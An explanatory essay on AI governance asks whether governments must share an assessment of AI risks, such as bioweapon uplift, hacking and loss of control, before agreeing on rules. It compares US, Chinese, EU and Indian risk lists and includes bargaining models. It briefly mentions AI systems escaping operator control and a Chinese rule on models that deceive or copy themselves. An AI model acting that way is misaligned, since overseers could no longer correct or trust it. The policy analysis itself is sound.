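# Whether states can agree on which AI risks matter before agreeing on rules

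## What it means to agree on a risk before agreeing on a rule

The first international summit on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence took place at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Since then governments have signed further declarations, commissioned scientific reports and set up public bodies to test AI models, but they have been slower to agree on common rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary at the start of 2026.

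One view is that governments do not see the same danger, and that they need to agree on it before they can write a common rule. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for past progress on problems such as climate change. The rival view is that states sign rules for their own reasons and agree on the danger later, if at all.

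It is hard to judge between these views while "agreeing on the risk" can mean several things. Bengio and colleagues define a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A risk assessment is an estimate of what harm could occur, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments have a *shared* assessment when several of them accept a statement about a risk as a basis for discussion or action. A rule is a commitment, either legally binding or political, about what states or developers must or must not do.

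### Four terms from AI policy

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models". A rule written for frontier models therefore covers different models each year.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computers or help build a weapon. Some are sets of exam questions for the model. Others, called uplift studies, compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

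Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts think such cases are implausible, while others think they could lead to human extinction.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it would build the public sector's ability to test for safety. By May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which committed them to work together on that science.

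### Four things that states can agree on

Governments can agree that a danger exists, such as a frontier model helping someone with almost no laboratory experience to make a biological weapon. They can also agree on how likely and how severe that danger is, how it ranks against others, and what evidence would show that it has arrived. Agreement that the danger exists has been much the easiest to reach, and it has not led to agreement on the other points.

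At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared themselves "especially concerned" about AI risks in biotechnology and saw a potential for catastrophic harm. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, 27 governments and the EU were more specific, agreeing that a model able to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, does not list China among the signatories. Both texts describe the harm only as possible, using the words "potential" and "could", so a government that puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can sign the same sentence as one that puts it at one in twenty thousand.

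**How likely, and how bad.** In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked for the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The question included laboratory accidents and outbreaks in which AI played no part, so the spread does not measure disagreement about AI alone. But estimating how much risk AI adds requires a baseline, and these respondents disagreed widely about that baseline.

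The direct evidence on what AI adds can also be read in more than one way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that model building a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. The median forecaster in the survey had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. But only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to a quarter of what they would otherwise be, and also with AI raising them to more than two and a half times that level.

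Other work suggests that AI helps novices more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the novice trial. In the AI group, 27 people had carried the wrong DNA fragments into one of the core tasks, and the models had often given bad advice. Of the 29 who began the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed, 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about models now on sale. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard in any case.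 Two governments could read all of this in good faith and still assign the risk different probabilities.

Shared evidence can still bring estimates closer together. When Parry and colleagues told their respondents the trial's result and showed them one another's forecasts, the range narrowed notably and the median fell to 0.2%. It is impossible to tell how much of this change came from the evidence and how much from seeing the other forecasts. Of the 65 people who answered again, none of whom was negotiating for a country, 30 did not change their estimate.

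States can also share an assessment of a risk without agreeing on a number. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests that a useful consensus could be as simple as agreeing on what nobody knows.

Governments can agree on how likely a risk is and still rank it differently. Suppose they all accepted the 0.3% figure and counted only an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. That comes to 300 expected deaths a year worldwide. A health ministry with a heavy burden of ordinary disease might rank this risk low. A defence ministry might rank it near the top, because the real toll could be many times larger and because someone would have caused the outbreak on purpose. More laboratory trials would not settle which ministry is right.

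States ranking AI risks must also consider the risk of having too little AI. Pouget and colleagues note that many countries, including China, France and poorer states, may worry more about missing the technology's benefits than about its most extreme risks. Ireland's representative on the expert panel for an early version of the international report dissented, calling its tone "excessively negative". In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister tied AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. The report's editors also had to rank risks. They limited the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. At the summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for human control of the technology, as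 Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

To judge whether a risk has arrived, governments might look to a test score, a laboratory trial or an actual attack. In 2025 the first two gave conflicting evidence. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving problems with laboratory procedures, while the novice trial of the same summer found no significant benefit. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic both released models with extra safeguards that year without definitive evidence that the models were dangerous. Anthropic said that it could not rule out the danger, and OpenAI called its own step precautionary. A government with the same standard of proof would have acted then, while one that wanted a clear positive laboratory result would have waited. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July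 2026 that clear evidence might arrive only after the chance to use it had passed, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Naming the evidence in advance does not guarantee that anyone will respond to it. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a particular test. Most participants did not expect this before 2030. A model had done it by April 2025, yet the median in the later survey by Parry and colleagues was again 0.3%. The respondents and the wording differed, so the comparison does not show that experts ignored their own forecasts. Still, it suggests why negotiators want a trigger, meaning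 an observable condition, agreed in advance, that obliges a state to report or act whatever its officials believe by then.

A great advantage of agreeing on evidence is that it does not require agreement about likelihood. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all moved in the same direction. A sceptic and a pessimist can name the same test and expect opposite results from it. The governments at Seoul tried something similar. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they undertook to agree collectively on thresholds beyond which an AI model's risks would be severe without safeguards, without having settled how likely such a model was.

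### Three kinds of rule

Rules differ in how much they require of the states that accept them. A statement of principle, such as the Bletchley Declaration, sets out an aim without prescribing specific actions. Another example is the understanding that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi reached at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

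A duty to report obliges someone to pass on information when a specified thing happens. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, commit to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. For the biological example, the equivalent between states would be a promise to tell other governments when a model passes an agreed test.

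A limit on what may be built or released either bans something outright or allows it only under certain conditions. Some companies have set themselves "if-then" limits, which require them to add safeguards if a model reaches a given level of danger. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025.

The kinds of agreement that a rule needs seem to depend on what the rule requires. To declare that AI should not help anyone make a biological weapon, governments need only accept that it might. To report a test result, they need to agree on the test, the score and who runs it, but a government that thinks the danger remote can join easily because it expects to have nothing to report. A ban on letting anyone download a model that could give such help takes something of value from particular companies and countries, so it matters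 a great deal how likely governments think the danger is and how they rank it against other risks. Distributional conflict, meaning disagreement over who bears a rule's burdens and who gets its benefits, also matters a great deal, and it can persist even when governments agree completely about the danger.

### Three possible orders

States may agree on an assessment of a risk before they agree on a rule, after it, or as the two develop together. If the assessment comes first, the record would show governments accepting a common estimate before they negotiate, then changing their positions because of it. If the rule comes first, governments would sign while their estimates are still far apart, and any shared assessment would come later, perhaps from data that the rule obliges them to collect. If the two develop together, there would be successive versions of each, with changes in one prompting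 changes in the other.

Dates alone are not enough to decide between these. A scientific report may come out years before a treaty without influencing it, and an accident or a cheap new technology may prompt both the report and the treaty. Deciding requires some record of why governments acted when they did.

The order in which states agree on a risk and a rule can also depend on whether they are agreeing that the risk exists or on how likely it is. At Bletchley, governments accepted that the danger existed and issued a statement of principle in the same document. Their agenda included both building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies, which they expected to differ. They therefore agreed on a rule at the same time as they agreed that the danger existed, but before they agreed on its likelihood, since the scientific report meant to inform them did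 not yet exist.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **November 2023:** At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China among them, sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- **May 2024:** In Seoul, 27 governments and the EU undertake to agree on thresholds for severe risk; China does not sign.
- **January 2025:** Yoshua Bengio and a team of experts publish the first *International AI Safety Report*.
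- **2025:** The UN launches its own scientific panel on AI, which UNU's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* likens to the UN's climate panel.
- **February 2026:** Bengio's team publishes the second *International AI Safety Report*.
- **July 2026:** The UN panel releases its preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
- **September 2026:** The US and Chinese presidents agree to create a channel for AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
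- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

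## How national assessments of AI risk differ

At Bletchley in 2023, the American and Chinese governments signed the same statement about catastrophic harm from AI. The domestic documents they have written since then have much less in common. The main American one, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is almost entirely about hacking. The nearest Chinese equivalent covers weapons, jobs, loss of control over AI and forbidden content.

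### How a government arrives at its list

Any official list of AI dangers rests on a threat assessment, a government's own judgement of what endangers it, often based partly on secret information. The secret part can be large. The American order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, then decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share results with AI developers and researchers, but the order makes no provision for sharing them with other governments.

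A ministry in India or Brazil therefore cannot check the American threshold, and it may have trouble running its own tests. In a submission to the UN, the OECD (2026) linked gaps in poorer countries' AI governance to shortages of computing power, data, skills and money.

Which agencies are in charge also matters. The American order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that defends civilian networks. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, has only a consultative role. In China, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, arranged the release of the country's first AI safety framework in 2024. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, led the drafting, according to Geopolitechs'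 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

A spying agency can be expected to look for hacking, and an internet regulator for bad content. But the choice of agency could also reflect existing concerns, since a White House already worried about hacking would naturally turn to the NSA. The documents alone do not show which explanation is right.

Washington and Beijing also see each other's AI as a danger. One stated aim of the American order is to protect American ideas from theft by adversaries. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat. It also describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, after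 which the Chinese company Alibaba banned internal use of the model. Such fears seem hard to include in a shared assessment, because each government sees the other as the source of the danger.

Finally, what governments want from AI affects how much they will put in writing. Trump called off a signing ceremony for the American order in May 2026, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the version he signed in June was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). China's cabinet adopted a plan in August 2025 to spread AI throughout society. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from the Chinese state think tank CAICT, presents safety as something to build into that drive for growth so that it can last.

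### Four official lists

The table compares the United States, China, the European Union and India. The Indian entry is a minister's statement of priorities, so it carries less weight than the other three.

| Government and document | Risks named | Ranking | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | AI-assisted hacking; theft of American technology | Cybersecurity first; no test for any other danger | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
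| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Forbidden content; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; abuse of open-source models; loss of control; effects on jobs | Content remains a central concern; a rubric grades risks | A risk's grade under the rubric |
| European Union: code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Four risks side by side | A model's entry into the AI Act's "systemic risk" class |
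| India: technology minister's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Unequal access to AI and computing power | Access and inclusion tied to safety | None |

When a model crosses the United States' threshold, nobody has to report or act, so the threshold is not a trigger in the full sense. The developer may give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, but the order expressly rules out reading this as a licence requirement.

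The order also treats the most dangerous models as useful. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this view, that AI is both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A government that holds it has a reason to want defenders to get such models quickly, however dangerous it thinks they are.

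The president's order calls for a threshold only for hacking. It does not mention biological weapons, mass manipulation or loss of control, but this does not show that American officials dismiss those risks. Tanner and colleagues note that the standards institute's AI centre signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and California requires companies to report incidents involving loss of control.

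The first version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published by TC260 in 2024, classified AI risks and set out ways to deal with them. Geopolitechs describes it as a "toolbox" and not a law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the second version a significant evolution, with new attention to the labour market and weapons of mass destruction alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on what AI systems write. The second version also adds technical advice for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

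A separate TC260 standard from 2024 shows more clearly how much weight each risk is given. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes two of its provisions. Companies must treat "with caution" any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. They must also suspend any user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row, or five times in one day. The second provision is specific enough for a regulator to enforce immediately, but the first gives companies little idea of when they must act. Part of the difference may be practical, as it is much easier to count forbidden prompts than to measure deception.

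*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice. They are close to the risks AI companies were already examining. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, so the EU's main addition is manipulation. The four risks do not include jobs or access to the technology.

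The EU also has economic hopes for AI, and in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" uses by 16 months. At the UN meeting in Geneva that July, according to Tanner and colleagues, the EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The American representative talked about adoption and economic growth.

**India.** *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, says that India and many other countries of the Global South see AI governance differently, as a question of who can use frontier models and on what conditions. This fits the Indian minister's emphasis on fair access to computing power. Neither the European list of systemic risks nor the American order addresses this concern in the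 same form, though the order does offer access to hospitals and banks in the United States.

### What comparisons of American and Chinese documents have found

Wasil and Durgin collected public statements about extreme AI risk from officials and leading experts in China and the United States. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched American sources in a similar way. They found many such statements. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Don Beyer, an American congressman, had said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

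Wasil and Durgin looked for people who acknowledged such risks, and say their search was not systematic. A search like this will succeed in any country with enough AI researchers. It shows that the ideas circulate in both places, so a negotiator would not have to explain loss of control from scratch, but it doesn't show how many experts disagree or whether anyone in power is listening.

A later, more systematic comparison covered 44 American and Chinese documents in their original languages, using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance texts. It graded how much the documents overlapped in what they treated as risks and how they proposed to govern them. The overlap was strong or moderate for concerns about algorithmic transparency (whether people can tell how a system reaches its results) and system reliability. The documents also tended to agree that many different groups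 should have a say in governance and that AI could itself improve safety.

These are mostly everyday concerns. Banks in Shanghai and Chicago both want software that works, and their governments want them to have it. Agreement on such concerns could support joint technical standards, but it is weak evidence that the two governments would accept limits on their most capable models.

The comparison has other limits. The researchers gathered the documents in April 2024 and reported no formal measure of how closely the graders agreed. Some of the documents came from companies, so part of the overlap may be between firms that read the same research. Trump has since rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, one of the most important American texts of that period, and the order he signed in 2026 has a much narrower subject. If one change of president can alter the American list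 of risks this much, any overlap researchers measure may last only until the next election.

### Capacity or safety: the UN consultation

The UN invited all 193 member states to take part on equal terms in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Beforehand, it gathered more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026); most of the other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means acquiring the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI.

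The questionnaire did not ask about AI's dangers, so it does not show that governments care less about them than other respondents do. According to the OECD's completed form, respondents saw seven themes and chose up to four that reflected their priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. Respondents were also choosing where they themselves wanted to act, and governments build capacity, which campaign groups mostly do not do.

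The safety option, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", was also broad. It covers anything from a faulty hiring tool to an engineered pandemic, so two respondents who ticked it may have had different risks in mind.

*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society was the largest group. This makes it harder to explain the difference in priorities as rich countries worrying about safety while poor countries worry about access. If campaigners in Nairobi chose safety and their government chose capacity, the difference probably comes from what governments are responsible for. Breaking down the results by both region and type of respondent would help settle this.

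Many governments may also see their lack of AI capacity as a danger in itself. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the Geneva meeting as a discussion of risks from the widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Most of those countries already depend on two foreign powers, whereas a rogue AI is still a predicted risk.

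The meeting's co-chairs listed these divides among four areas of emerging convergence, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's digital technology office (UN ODET). Agreeing that the divides exist does not commit anyone to paying to close them. In its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress on commitments that states had already made.

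### Do the major powers already share a list of four extreme risks?

While the UN dialogue was meeting, a Mumbai think tank launched a report elsewhere in Geneva with a much more hopeful account. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes a global compact on extreme AI risks. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that co-hosted the launch, sets out the four risks on which governments are supposedly converging:

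- AI-powered cyberattacks, including attacks that reach the systems controlling nuclear weapons
- help with making biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a mass scale
- irreversible loss of human control over AI systems

The essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls these the four risks that "nobody disputes". Thomas Greminger, the centre's director, argued at the launch that shared perceptions of a threat may be enough for countries to cooperate, even when they are strategic rivals (Greminger, 2026).

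The European code lists all four risks. China's framework includes weapons and loss of control, and its concern with content overlaps with the third. The American order sets a threshold for the first and does not cover the others. For those in the United States, the essay relies on state laws in California and New York and on a draft bill in Congress. Its evidence from elsewhere includes the internal policies of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and of a Shanghai laboratory. These are signs of interest, but a company's policy does not commit its government. The report draws on expert consultations in several regions, according to the launch notice, GCSP's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), and experts may well agree more than the governments they advise.

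Other observers who see convergence give a different list. Participants at a July 2026 policy forum, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought that international discussions were converging on labour market disruption, biosecurity and effects on personal autonomy, along with present harms such as deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Only biosecurity and cyberattacks clearly match the Strategic Foresight Group's four risks. Loss of control, which ICT4Peace calls the "most profound" of the four, is missing from the forum summary.

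The same name can also cover different dangers, most clearly in the case of manipulation. China's 2024 TC260 standard counts content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system as a security risk. A European regulator enforcing the code's rule on harmful manipulation might regard the same text as ordinary political speech, and a government's campaign to drown it out as manipulation. Chinese and European officials could therefore sign the same statement condemning AI-driven manipulation, each with the other side's conduct in mind.

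Cyberattacks raise a related problem. The American and Chinese governments are both potential victims of bioterrorism, but with AI-assisted hacking, each is also a potential attacker. According to the essay, government intelligence teams have already documented hostile states using frontier models to automate attacks. AI-assisted hacking gets the most official American attention of any AI risk, but to reach a shared assessment of it, the two governments would have to discuss their own cyberattacks on each other.

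The claim that the United States and China share an interest is stronger for biological weapons. In May 2026 Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Both governments would be worse off if such people got these models, and keeping the models from them probably wouldn't require either government to give up anything it wants. The two may still weigh the risk differently, because the evidence on how much AI helps novices make biological weapons is mixed.

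It is also unclear how seriously Beijing takes catastrophic risk in general. Some participants at the July forum thought Chinese policymakers would take it seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Others thought recent model releases and American actions had already begun to change policymakers' minds. The participants did agree that categories of risk from international safety reports now appear in Chinese law.

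The Strategic Foresight Group warns in its report that rules on AI developers need the cooperation of the few states where those developers are based. It proposes that importing countries also set safety conditions on the AI they buy. Countries would have less need for this plan if they were confident that the United States and China would agree.

### Which disagreements could more evidence settle?

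*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) presents a method for sorting disagreements about AI. It uses several large language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show, and to label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. It then compares optimists with pessimists, pair by pair, to find where their reasoning differed.

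The models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about whether AI threatens human existence and classified 82% as reaching incompatible conclusions. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and rarely about current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where one question was whether comfort from a machine counts as human connection.

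A dispute can involve several kinds of disagreement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would go to a few people and whether the labour market would adjust without government help, which are questions about causes. They also disagreed about whether the change was worth the instability, which is a question about values.

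Unlike podcast guests, governments may hold classified test results and have economies to protect. Researchers can still apply the same method to the official documents above if they add a category for national position.

Governments may disagree about facts, such as whether a particular model can currently break into an electricity company's network. They may well disagree about this more than public commentators do, because some governments hold evidence that others have never seen. More evidence could settle such disputes if governments share it or produce it together. Secrecy is the obstacle, because a test that shows how well a model attacks networks may also show which networks are weak.

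Governments also disagree about cause and effect, including what will happen next. They may differ on whether compulsory testing before release would prevent attacks or mainly give a rival time to catch up, and on whether publishing a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, helps attackers more than defenders. Evidence can help answer these questions, but it tends to arrive slowly, and by then newer models are in use. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months in structured discussion and still converged very little. Disagreements that evidence could settle in principle may therefore last longer than a negotiation.

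Better measurement cannot settle disagreements about values, such as whether criticism of a ruling party is a harm, or how many ordinary injuries should count as much as a small chance of catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, against about 5% of their forecasts. If officials do the same, their governments could spend years gathering data that cannot resolve their dispute. On questions of value, governments can bargain, agree to differ, or write a rule narrow enough to avoid the subject, as with a protocol on terrorists.

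Governments can still disagree over who gains and who loses from AI rules after they have resolved all their other disagreements. Suppose one government had three-quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power and another had almost none. The burden of a limit on building frontier models would fall mostly on the first. The second would lose little from that limit but might lose a great deal from a rule restricting who may use the models. The two would probably also prioritize different risks. More evidence would not resolve their disagreement, but money, guaranteed access or a share of the computing power might, which is roughly what the South Centre was asking for.

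It is hard to tell from the outside whether a government's stated view of AI risk reflects its reading of the evidence or its interests. A government that profits from fast releases has a reason to say that the evidence of danger is weak, and one that has fallen behind has a reason to say that it is strong. Koçak and colleagues caution that they studied the reasons people gave, which may differ from the reasons they held, and this caution applies even more to diplomats. A partial test is whether a government that said it was waiting for proof changes its position when good shared evidence arrives. If it does not, its objection was probably about something else.

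## When shared knowledge helps a bargain and when it hurts

A government that still refuses a rule after good evidence arrives may have been bargaining in bad faith, or it may have learned from the evidence that the danger falls mainly on others. In several of the simple models that economists and political scientists have built of how information affects bargaining, better knowledge makes agreement harder.

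### A rule that costs 3 and a disaster that costs 10

Two states, A and B, are considering a common rule, such as testing every frontier model before release. Each state loses 3 by adopting it, in whatever units they use to count losses. The rule works only if both adopt it, and then it removes the danger completely. Without the rule, any state hit by a disaster loses 10.

If the disaster would hit both states, a state that puts its probability at p expects to lose 10p without the rule. It accepts the rule if 10p is greater than 3, so p must be above 0.3. Suppose A's estimate is 0.4 and B's is 0.1. A expects to lose 4 and wants the rule, while B expects to lose 1 and refuses. Evidence that raises B's estimate to 0.4 produces agreement without either state paying the other. Their estimates don't have to match, since a state at 0.35 and a state at 0.9 would both sign.

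Suppose instead that the disaster is certain but will hit only one of the two states, and neither knows which. Each has an even chance of losing 10, so each expects to lose 5, and both accept the rule at a cost of 3 each. Then experts discover that the victim will be A. B would now lose 3 with the rule and nothing without it, so it refuses unless A pays it at least 3. A gains 7 from the rule and could afford to pay. But the two states now have to agree on a payment, and if they fail, A loses 10, when the rule would have cost the two states only 6 in total.

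Both states therefore have a reason to sign before the experts report. Each loses 3 by signing early. If they wait for the report and cannot arrange a payment, each has an even chance of being the victim and an expected loss of 5, even though the report is perfectly accurate.

| What both states believe | Expected loss without the rule | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster hits both, with probability 0.1 | A 1, B 1 | No |
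| The disaster hits both, with probability 0.4 | A 4, B 4 | Yes |
| It is certain to hit one, and the odds are even | A 5, B 5 | Yes |
| It is certain to hit one, and the odds are 75% that it is A | A 7.5, B 2.5 | Only if A pays B at least 0.5 |
| It is certain to hit A | A 10, B 0 | Only if A pays B at least 3 |

An AI assessment could help or hurt a bargain, depending on the danger. A contagious virus crosses borders, so a finding that AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely should work like the rise from 0.1 to 0.4. A study of AI-assisted hacking could work more like the naming of the victim. If it showed that one country's hospitals and power grid ran on much less secure software than another's, the better-defended country would learn that it could manage without the rule.

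### Why a state that wants the rule anyway is not believed

So far the evidence has come from experts whom both states trust. Suppose instead that only A has seen it. B knows that A's evidence puts the probability of a disaster for both at either 0.1 or 0.4, and B thinks the two are equally likely. If the rule costs A 3, both states want it only when the probability is 0.4, so B can believe what A reports.

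But perhaps A's companies already test their models, so the rule costs A only 0.5. A then wants the rule in either case and will report 0.4 whatever the evidence shows. B knows this, so it learns nothing from the report and keeps using the average of 0.25. It expects to lose 2.5 without the rule, so it rejects a rule that would cost it 3. If the true figure was 0.4, both states are worse off as a result.

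Economists call free, non-binding messages like A's report "cheap talk". The standard analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which an informed sender advises a receiver who then makes a decision. If the two want the same thing, the sender can report exactly what it knows. As their interests diverge, the receiver can believe only rough categories, such as "high" or "low", and if their interests diverge far enough, it can believe nothing the sender says.

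When a state cites a classified AI evaluation, its rivals may suspect it of serving its own interests. If Washington announced that a secret test had found a severe danger and then proposed a rule, Beijing would ask what Washington stood to gain from it. A warning is more credible when the proposed rule would place a heavy burden on the state giving the warning.

A could also convince B by giving up something worth 1 before the talks, perhaps by delaying its own best model. If the probability is 0.1, the rule reduces A's expected loss by 1 but imposes a burden of 0.5. The net gain is only 0.5, so A would not give up 1 to persuade B. If the probability is 0.4, the net gain is 3.5 and the sacrifice is worthwhile. B can therefore infer the probability from whether A makes the sacrifice. Letting B run the test itself would waste less, though A may have to show B the model.

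Non-binding talk can still be useful when rivals mainly need reassurance. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two players who would both prefer that neither acquired new weapons, but who would each arm if they expected the other to. There is also a chance that either player will arm regardless. If that chance is small enough, talk alone can almost eliminate the arms race. So statements of restraint on AI might do some good if the American and Chinese governments would both rather slow down but each doubts the other, though they would do little if either is determined to win.

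States could have an international organisation assess AI risks, but those that most need a neutral assessor may be the least willing to appoint one. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* models states that misrepresent their preferences to pull a common policy towards the one they favour. In the model, they delegate to an international body only if their interests are already fairly close and they know each other's preferences fairly well. On this reasoning, rival governments would be much more willing to accept an AI panel that only advises them than one whose findings bind them.

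### Pooling information and dividing the gains

States often have to choose between several possible rules, which makes honesty even harder. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, built on the theory of cheap talk to study two states that both gain from coordinating but do not know whether the same arrangement is best for both of them.

Suppose states A and B are choosing between requiring tests before release and limiting computing power. Either rule would be better for both states than no common rule, and each state holds part of the evidence about how well the rules would work. If both states do best under the same rule, they should pool what they know. If A does better under tests and B under the limit, each has a reason to slant its evidence towards the rule it favours. Neither can be sure in advance which situation it is in.

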